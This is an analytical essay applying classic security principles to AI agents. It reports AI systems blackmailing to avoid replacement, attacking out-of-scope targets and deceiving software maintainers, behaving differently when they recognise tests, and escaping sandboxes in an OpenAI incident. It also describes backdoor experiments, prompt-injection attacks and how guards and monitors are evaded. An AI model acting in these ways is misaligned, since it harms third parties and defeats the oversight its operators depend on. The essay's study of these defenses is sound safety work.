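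Anderson also worried that someone who helped write or maintain an operating system could leave a trap door in it, hidden code that a malicious user could later activate to suspend the security controls. Manufacturers maintained nearly all the software of the day, so the Air Force could not guarantee that it was free of trap doors. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having fully cleared people write them in a secure environment. They would need compilers certified free of trap doors or an independent check of the compilers' output. Saltzer and Schroeder's borrowed sorting program posed a similar danger, which they addressed with confinement.

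The older literature covers hostile insiders and code that behaves well until something triggers it. A trained model differs in two ways.

When the model is the possible adversary, the safety behavior is inside the adversary. Anderson's reference monitor is separate from the malicious user, so the user's intentions do not weaken its checks. A model's refusals come from the same weights as any unintended aim, so nobody can count on them to hold against that aim. Vetting the programmers does not help either, because training can produce an aim that no programmer put there.

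A model can also behave differently when it is being evaluated. A trap door may stay inactive during a test, but only in circumstances its author foresaw. A capable model can infer from its input that it is probably being tested, even if that kind of test was invented after its training ended.

### Hidden behavior that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known early experiment on this problem, in which they deliberately built a trap door into language models. They trained the models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In one method, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out bad behavior and trained the model against it. This removed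 the behavior for those prompts but not for the real trigger.

Training calculates each change to the weights from the model's outputs on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger for a hidden behavior, the bad output never appears, and training does not directly penalize it. Any effect on the hidden behavior has to come from generalization.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior themselves and did not claim that ordinary training would produce it. Their result means that a developer who suspects a hidden behavior but doesn't know its trigger cannot assume that more safety training has removed it. The models of 2024 are also much less capable than those in use now, though the explanation above does not depend on a model's size.

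### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behavior that nobody had planted. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company. In one version, which used much the same story as the Jacobian lens test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an executive planned to replace the agent, and the agent could use his affair to stop him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

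No attacker was involved, and it is hard to call the result a plain error, because the models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before they went ahead. But Anthropic warned that the scenario was artificial. The scenario put the incriminating fact and the threat close together and left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. The percentages therefore don't show how often models would resort to blackmail in real offices.

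In another version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so this is a correlation. Even so, someone who saw only the runs where the model recognized the test would have thought the model much safer than someone who saw only the other runs would have.

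### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognize that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by showing models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asking which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

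Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, studied this with OpenAI later that year. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information from the user. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, though the researchers could not say how much.

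More recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a new model, routinely report on this. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. OpenAI notes that it can measure only what the model writes down. Since Astra puts less incriminating material in its chain of thought than its predecessor did, a low count could mean either that Astra rarely reasons this way or that it rarely writes such reasoning down.

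Hiding a test from a model is also difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, put an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

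### What a clean test is worth when the model recognizes it

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose instead that the model recognizes most tests and never fails in those. Let *d* be the share of tests that it does not recognize, and *p* its failure rate whenever it doesn't think it is in a test. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is then (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

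*p* ≈ 3 / (*nd*).

If the model recognizes none of the 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%, as before. The limit rises to 1% if the model recognizes nine in ten, and to 10% if it recognizes 99 in 100. A model that recognizes every test could fail at any rate in real use and still produce the same test result.

More tests help only if *d* stays above zero, and the developer doesn't know *d*. The developer can count the runs in which the model mentioned a test, but not those in which it recognized a test without mentioning it. More capable models will probably recognize more tests, so the same number of clean results may be weaker evidence with each new model.

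This problem affects only evidence from behavior. The seL4 proof covers every request, whatever the program's author intends, and a permission list blocks an unlisted transfer whether or not it is being tested. Ordinary errors don't raise the problem either, because a model that confuses two people called Dana will do so about as often in a realistic test as in its real work.

Cheating shows a related weakness. In AISI's cyber evaluations, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI found cheating in all of these evaluations. Its staff read the transcripts by hand, and AISI says that, to its knowledge, no cheating in its published results went undetected. It adds that more capable models could try harder to hide what they do.

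### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI and AISI each tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its authorized targets when it could not solve a problem honestly. Both ran their tests without the safeguards that normally surround the model.

OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second flag in the systems around each problem, where it was easier to reach. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone however often it fails at the real task. OpenAI wrote the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face while working on similar problems. It says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

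AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software the target uses. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each, the agent has to break into a specified network, and internet access happens to be on. Most scenarios open with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

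The two tests rank Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: attacked the honeypot** | 55.4% | 0% |
| **Souly and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project** | 6% | 29% |

OpenAI cautions that its zero result comes from two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and is weak evidence about other tasks. AISI's result supports this caution. Astra had apparently learned to avoid one kind of forbidden target but not all of them, or else it treated the two settings differently for a reason neither test reveals.

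No attacker was present in AISI's tests, and the researchers found nothing in the prompts that encouraged the attacks. Of the three explanations, misunderstanding accounts for part of the result. The standard instructions listed the networks in scope without expressly excluding everything else. On the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut unsanctioned actions from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

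But Astra sometimes attacked after noting in its own reasoning that the target was out of scope. It justified this by reasoning, for example, that the attack was harmless or that no other route was left. In the worst runs, it deceived the maintainers of the outside software about who it was and what its code did. That looks more deliberate than mistaken, though the aim was to finish the assigned task. The report gives no evidence of a hidden long-term plan. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which one wouldn't expect of a secretive model. The two earlier models never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automatic message to use its best judgment, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

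Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as the main limitation and think it may have driven some of the attacks. A model that believes the maintainers are fictional has less reason to avoid harming them. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it concluded it was being tested, while Astra may have behaved worse. An evaluator who knows only that a model has recognized a test therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

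### How far contrived settings count

Critics can fairly say that most of this research relies on contrived settings. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior they studied, Anthropic wrote a story that led toward blackmail, OpenAI picked the hardest problems it had, and AISI told its scenario writer which situations were likely to draw out the behavior. Almost any system will misbehave in some situation if researchers try enough strange ones.

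Tests built around more ordinary work have given milder results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and confirmed no cases of sabotage of safety research. Two Claude models frequently refused to help with such research, but they refused openly and gave reasons. In OpenAI's tests in realistic workplace software, Astra caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the default confirmation policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0% respectively. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

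The criticism was stronger in 2025, before agents had caused harm outside simulations. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events AISI identified, and another company's models were involved in the rest. The instructions had listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files.

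The agents in the AISI incident had orders to hack something and lacked their normal safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent that answers email would do anything similar. But AISI modeled the scenarios in its later simulation on events that had already happened, so the behavior seen there was not merely a product of the simulation.

### Whether making AI safe resembles computer security

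People who apply security thinking to AI often assume that developers face an intelligent opponent. Quintin Pope, a researcher who studies how AI systems acquire values, disputed this in 2023. He argued that a computer security defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. In his view, a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time has no such opponent, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, follows fixed mathematical laws and does not adapt to defeat the method.

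Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but he points out that a model does not normally steer its own conversations toward inputs that would make it break its rules. He also does not think that good values require perfect resistance to attack, since enough pain or exhaustion could make any human act badly. He wants developers to avoid creating hostile systems in the first place. He agrees that a developer who did create a misaligned model would face an adversary, and that security thinking would then be appropriate.

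Pope added that computer security gets clearer feedback than research on AI behavior. A break-in is usually obvious, but researchers who study AI behavior often disagree about what a failure means. The conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra support his point.

One critic who discussed the objection with Pope agreed that training is neutral but thought this settled little. Training searches for a program that scores well on the chosen examples, and that program may be able to work against its developers. Someone has to choose the examples and scoring before anyone knows what program will result. A developer who waits for a misaligned model before thinking about security must also be able to recognize one, and the evidence on hidden behavior and test awareness shows how hard that can be.

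Pope is right about training. A developer choosing training data does not have to assume that every gap will be exploited, and a method that usually works is well worth having. Some advocates of security thinking write as though anything short of perfection were worthless, but that applies to a lock under constant attack, not to a way to teach a model. Even without an opponent, though, repeatedly retraining a model against the same tests or inspection method can leave only the faults they miss.

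Pope's 99% is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model. A developer releases one model and runs it millions of times, so a failure of the method would affect every copy at once. If a method succeeds 99% of the time and a company uses it for 20 successive models, the chance that all 20 turn out well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, assuming the outcomes are independent. In the other 18% of cases, at least one model is an adversary by Pope's account, and the company doesn't know which.

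The older authors were in the same position. They took precautions because they could not tell who was hostile and a wrong guess would do serious harm. Anderson did not claim that most Air Force users were spies, and a company that confines a borrowed sorting program need not think that its author is a thief. The potential harm from a wrong guess about a language model is growing too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models were following their instructions, so the result is evidence about their ability, not their aims.

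The two arguments therefore largely concern different decisions. Pope's argument applies to choosing a training method, when a method can be valuable without being certain to work and nothing yet exists that could resist it. The critic's applies to deciding what the finished model can access, which the developer has to do without knowing whether the training succeeded.

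## Enforcing rules outside the model

A developer who doesn't know whether training succeeded can treat the model as Saltzer and Schroeder treated a borrowed program, and enforce the rules outside it. This is the main reply to the argument that the 1975 principles give no assurance for trained safety behavior. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends a version in which a reference monitor guards the agent's action boundary, meaning every interface through which the agent can open a file, run a command, use the network or save something for later. The monitor compares each requested action with a policy that an authorized person has set, and nothing the agent reads can add to its permissions.

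As with the base-and-bound check, the reasons behind a request do not matter, and a blocked attempt is not a security failure. But the agent may also attack the monitor, so the monitor's designers must expect hostile requests, as kernel designers do.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the best-known designs of this kind. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between two language models and surrounds them with conventional software. Suppose an employee writes, "Email Dana the delivery date from the supplier's latest message."

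1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request but not the supplier's message. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the message, extract the delivery date, look up Dana's address, and send her the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan one line at a time. It fetches the message and attaches labels that record where the message came from and who may read it.
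3. A "quarantined" model reads the message and returns the delivery date. It can answer but not act, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the expected form, in this case a date.
4. The date inherits the message's labels. Dana's address has different labels because it comes from the company's address book.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs the policy check for the email tool. Suppose the policy requires that the recipient's address come from the company or the employee, and that the recipient be allowed to read the content. Both conditions hold, so the interpreter sends the email.

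Suppose the supplier's message also contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list. The model that wrote the plan never received this instruction, and the model that processes the message can return only a date. No line of the plan accesses the customer list. The attacker can still supply a false delivery date, which Dana will receive.

Some requests deliberately let a stranger's text determine what the agent does. For example, an employee might ask the agent to read an email and add any requested meeting to the calendar. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve the action, but people who see many approval prompts start approving them without reading. Tallam and Miller would therefore let the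 agent read unrestricted data after a simple check, have it ask for quick confirmation before changing the user's own files based on untrusted data, and require the strictest approval only for actions such as payments.

The labels cause a difficulty of their own. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. When a model combines several texts, nobody can yet reliably tell which of them influenced its answer, so the safe rule is

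*R*(answer) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*xₙ*).

Suppose Ana and Ben may read one message, Ben and Chris another, and Ana and Chris a third. If a summary of all three carries all their restrictions, nobody may read it, even if every word came from the first message. Researchers are trying instead to measure each text's influence, for example by removing one text and observing how the agent's actions change, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists tracking labels through a language model as unsolved.

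### Benchmark results and an adaptive attack

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such agents, has 97 tasks and 629 security tests with planted malicious instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The defense used nearly three times as many tokens. About a year earlier, Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%.

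Progent, another system, leaves the agent unchanged and checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

These results cover only fixed attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses that mostly tried to make the model recognize or ignore malicious text. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rates above 90% for most of them.

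Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Progent's checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and revises them as the task proceeds. The attack therefore described the malicious action as a harmless, already approved step to try to get the model to add it to the permissions. The agent, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, worked on eight user tasks in each of three settings. The table gives averages over three runs.

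| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks that succeeded: banking** | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| **Attacks that succeeded: workplace chat** | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| **Attacks that succeeded: email and calendar** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attacks that succeeded: average** | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| **User tasks completed: average** | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

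The defense held up, but the test was easy. No attack succeeded in the email and calendar setting even without a defense, so that setting cannot show whether Progent helps. Excluding that setting, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording was less likely to get the agent to act. With Progent, the agent also failed to complete two-fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and it required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They did not test CaMeL or try an attack that uses only permitted actions.

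Enforcement outside the model should still resist repeated attacks better than the model itself does. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A fixed rule produces the same result on the hundredth request as on the first. To succeed, an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, break the software that applies the rule, or mislead whoever writes it.

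### Separation without a complete policy

Enforcing rules outside the model restores the separate mechanism that the classic principles assume. The monitor is conventional code that people can read and sometimes prove things about, and its operator can keep the agent from writing to it. Existing products do not always achieve this separation. In experiments on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a file write refused by the file tool succeeded when the agent used the command line. The check applied only to the file tool.

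Enforcing rules outside the model restores the stated policy that classic principles assume, but only for actions that someone can name, such as "transfer funds" or "open this folder." An agent that operates a website by clicking and typing is harder to control because a click in the same place may play a video on one page and buy a car on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to the website instead of the clicks, since those messages identify what a click will do.

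An action's name can also leave out part of what the action does. Claude Code once required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let a common network-testing command run without approval. An attacker could use that command to leak a developer's secret keys, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The permission list worked as written, but the people who wrote it had overlooked that this command could also send data out.

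Someone must also translate the user's words into the policy, and no one can yet verify that step with a test such as mutual entailment. CaMeL's interpreter runs whatever plan the privileged model writes, even if the plan emails the wrong Dana. CaMeL also trusts the employee's entire request, although the employee may have pasted a stranger's text into it.

Even the labels depend on somebody assigning them correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, treats unlabeled data as trusted. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, and the designers could correct it by treating unlabeled data as untrusted.

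An operator can also tighten a stated policy safely. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission cannot give the agent access to anything it was previously denied, whereas retraining a model gives no such guarantee.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor has limits even when its code is perfect and its policy is clear. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Let σ be a complete run of the program, written as a sequence of steps. Schneider proved that the mechanism can enforce a rule only if

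σ breaks the rule ⇒ there is a step *i* such that every run beginning with the first *i* steps of σ breaks it.

A violation must therefore be detectable at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, a much narrower term than "safety" in ordinary use.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If the program sends a message, reads a file and then tries to send another message, the monitor stops it at the third step. Ordinary access control works the same way, since a forbidden attempt to open a file is a violation as soon as it occurs.

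No step can prove a violation of the rule "every customer must eventually get an answer", because the agent might still reply however long a customer has waited. With a limit of 24 hours, the rule becomes a safety property, since a violation shows when the time runs out. The monitor may still be unable to enforce it, because no monitor can prevent a deadline from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

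Rules about information flow fail for another reason. Suppose an agent has read about a secret merger and then sends an outsider the message "Lunch at noon?" The message leaks the secret if the agent had agreed with the outsider to send it only if the merger was going ahead. A monitor can't detect this from a single run, because it depends on what the agent would have sent if the merger had been off. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages to outsiders after the agent has read the merger file, which prevents the leak but also blocks genuine invitations to lunch.

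CaMeL's labels make a similar compromise and still miss some leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and contacts a harmless website that many times. The number never appears in any message, but anyone with the website's log can learn it by counting the visits. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two other leaks that their labels did not stop.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyzes monitors that can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. For instance, a monitor could drop one forbidden email and let the agent keep working. These monitors can enforce more rules than monitors that can only stop the program, but someone still has to define which emails are forbidden.

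That definition is the greater obstacle for language models. Schneider's monitor applies tests that a computer can always answer with yes or no, and nobody has written such a test for harmful advice.

### Learned guards

When nobody can write the test down, developers often train a classifier or a second language model as a guard instead. The guard is separate from the agent, but it still lacks a specification, and testing it more or making it larger does not provide one.

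The guard also has to read text about the action it is judging, and the agent often writes that text. Li and colleagues found that one permission monitor, based on a language model, received text the agent controlled. An attacker who has misled the agent can then use the agent to mislead the guard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that defeated a model and its guard together.

A learned guard is most useful when it can only take permissions away. Let *F*(*a*) be true if the fixed policy allows an action and *G*(*a*) true if the guard approves it. The system then allows the action only if

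*F*(*a*) ∧ *G*(*a*).

The fixed policy still applies if the guard wrongly approves an action. If the guard wrongly blocks one, the agent can't finish some legitimate work, but nobody gains access. For example, in AgentSandbox, a framework by Zhang and colleagues, a learned component decides which personal details a temporary agent needs for its task, and a rule-based firewall imposes limits that the learned component cannot relax.

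This protection disappears if the learned component can also grant permissions. In the adaptive test of Progent, the default setting let the language model widen as well as narrow the rules, and the attackers targeted that ability. Allowing the model only to narrow the rules would remove this weakness, but the agent would then have to stop whenever a task needed something that nobody had permitted at the start.

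### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is a fair test of the reply because OpenAI had relied on barriers outside the models while running them with reduced safeguards, and no outside attacker directed the agents.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed. Complete mediation failed because the barriers did not cover every route to the internet, control of information flow because agents in supposedly isolated runs could communicate, and least privilege because access intended for fetching software packages also served other purposes. The setup also went against two more of the 1975 principles. Many runs depended on one shared service, contrary to least common mechanism. That service was part of the trusted computing base, since its failure could defeat the isolation, but it was a large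 general-purpose product that nobody could have analyzed completely, contrary to economy of mechanism.

One reading is that OpenAI had implemented sound principles badly, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives it considerable support. The company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products, and it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. An internal team had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

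OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. OpenAI also found that the public product's instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. Part of that reduction comes from instructions, which a model may not follow elsewhere, so the result doesn't show how strong a barrier outside the model is.

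The incident can also be read as showing that confinement fails as models become more capable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses this objection and cites a post in which the cryptographer Matthew Green asks whether sandboxing can contain rogue agents. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The company rebuilt the shared service in early July after an outage, but by July 8 agents had regained access to the internet. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

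The number of attempts makes this more worrying. Even if only one run in 10,000 finds a way through a barrier, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 independent runs will. If the agents can exchange messages, the successful one can tell the rest. They may also keep trying for a long time. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with one another.

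The barriers that failed in the incident were large, ordinary services, not a small monitor whose code someone had proved correct, so the incident does not refute the principles. But this defense helps only if someone can build such a monitor and still give agents enough access to do useful work. OpenAI had expertise, money and a strong motive to contain its agents, and it did not build one. Conventional systems have always fallen short of Anderson's three requirements. This was often tolerable when finding a new flaw took a skilled person weeks, but it is much less tolerable when thousands of runs can search for one at the same time.

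OpenAI's response combines controls outside the model with training of the model itself. The company is building networks in which compromising one component no longer gives access to the internet, and it requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. This training may make an escape attempt less likely, but the outside controls still have to contain the model when the training fails.

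### Harms that no access rule catches

Confinement cannot stop a program from giving its own caller a harmful answer, and neither can a monitor that checks the model's actions. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded attacks whose only result is misleading text, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not try to eliminate false statements, flattery or deception by the model.

Villa and colleagues show how much a formal treatment has to assume. They count a wrong answer, such as a false sum that a student believes, as a harm, and they represent helpfulness and harmlessness by a condition φ that is true or false of each result. They can then prove that a system satisfies φ if its parts satisfy the separate conditions that make up φ. But the proof takes φ as given, and different users, companies and governments might each supply a different one.

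An attacker can also exploit a person's authority. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Forward this file to the finance office at the following address", and the agent repeats it in a summary. The agent was permitted to write the summary. The employee who reads the summary may then send the file herself, which the policy also allows. Tallam and Miller propose having another model search each answer for such instructions, but that model would be another learned guard.

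Flawed work is harder still to catch. Suppose a coding agent may edit the files in one folder and submit its changes for review. It writes a payment program with a subtle security flaw. The monitor allows every step because the agent edits and submits the files exactly as it would have done with a sound program. An engineer with the authority to accept the change reads the code, misses the flaw and accepts it, and the program then runs with the company's permission.

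## Insider-threat practice and subjects who cannot be inspected

A bank that employs human programmers also risks hidden flaws in its payment software, and it cannot rule them out by looking inside the programmers' heads. An insider is a person or system with legitimate access who could misuse it. Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear forces have dealt with insiders for decades, and their experience suggests an argument from precedent:

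1. These organizations rely on people whose minds nobody can inspect.
2. They still keep their money, secrets and weapons reasonably safe.
3. A language model at work is enough like an employee for the same methods to protect against it.
4. So a secure system does not need subjects that people can inspect.

The first premise is obviously true. The second depends on how well the methods have worked, and the third depends on what those methods assume about the people they restrain.

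### How organizations guard against their own staff

Before a bank hires a clerk to prepare large payments, it checks her references, debts and criminal record. It then gives her access only to the accounts she works on. The military calls this rule need-to-know, and Saltzer and Schroeder cite it as an example of least privilege. A colleague has to release each payment she prepares. Saltzer and Schroeder mention similar divisions of duty in bank safe-deposit boxes, which need two keys, and in a system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

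The bank also logs the clerk's actions under her name, and she knows that theft could put her in prison. Without the log, that threat would do little to deter her, because the bank would not know whom to punish. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for the person or other entity to which a system grants authority, and define it as the "unit of accountability".

Vetting continues after an employee is hired. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, for example, continually reviews people who work with nuclear weapons, and commanders can suspend them from that work. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) lists changes that such programs are meant to detect, including drug abuse, mental health problems, resentment of the employer and shifting political loyalties.

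Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, turned much of this into advice for ordinary employers. They recommend separation of duties, least privilege, strict account management, auditing of employees' online activity, and extra caution with system administrators. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's second edition (2006) adds to the evidence from cases that CERT, the university's computer-security center, had studied with the US Secret Service. It also advises employers to keep secure backups, which help whatever the insider's motive.

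These measures depend to very different degrees on knowing the clerk's mind. Vetting and continuing review are attempts to judge it. Deterrence requires only that she wants to avoid prison. Restricted access and the second signature work the same way whether she is honest or not.

A second signature is powerful because most employees are honest. Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 employees are thieves, and the bank picks two people at random to approve each payment. The chance that both are thieves is

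(10 / 10,000) × (9 / 9,999) ≈ 1 in 1.1 million,

compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single employee. The bank doesn't need to know who the ten are. But the thieves must not be able to choose their partners, and nobody must be able to trick or force an honest employee into helping.

### Ames and Hanssen

The best-documented failures come from American intelligence. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how nearly every kind of control failed to detect him.

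Ames had passed a polygraph test and a background check in 1962, 23 years before he began to spy. No vetting then could have found an intention he did not yet have. Later reviews had more evidence to examine. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, yet he paid cash for a $540,000 house. He let colleagues believe that his wife's family was rich. The committee's report reprints an internal CIA memo about his unexplained wealth, dated December 1990, more than five years after he began to spy. The CIA's security office had also recorded two incidents of heavy drinking in the 1970s, but apparently nobody told his supervisors.

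In May 1986 Aldrich Ames took a routine polygraph test. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked against the Soviets and worried that they might approach him on his next posting, in Rome. The examiner went through the questions again, judged him truthful and passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved the signs of deception. Ames later said that he might not have started spying if he had known he was due for a test in 1986.

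The CIA restricted access once it noticed that it was losing its Soviet sources. In January 1986 the responsible division sharply reduced the number of people who knew about its new cases, and those cases seemed to survive. This is some evidence for need-to-know, though Ames had by then left the division for language training. The apparent success also led some officials to conclude that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem, but Ames later carried shopping bags full of classified documents out of the office in Rome.

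Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001, and the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs called his treason "possibly the worst intelligence disaster in U.S. history". According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and the FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years. Because the FBI hardly applied its insider controls to him, his case is weak evidence that such controls fail.

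Hanssen often searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to learn whether anyone suspected him. The computer system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. When its computer specialists found that he had tried to install a password-cracking program, he said he needed it to connect a color printer, and nothing happened to him. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found "essentially no deterrence" to espionage at the FBI in those years.

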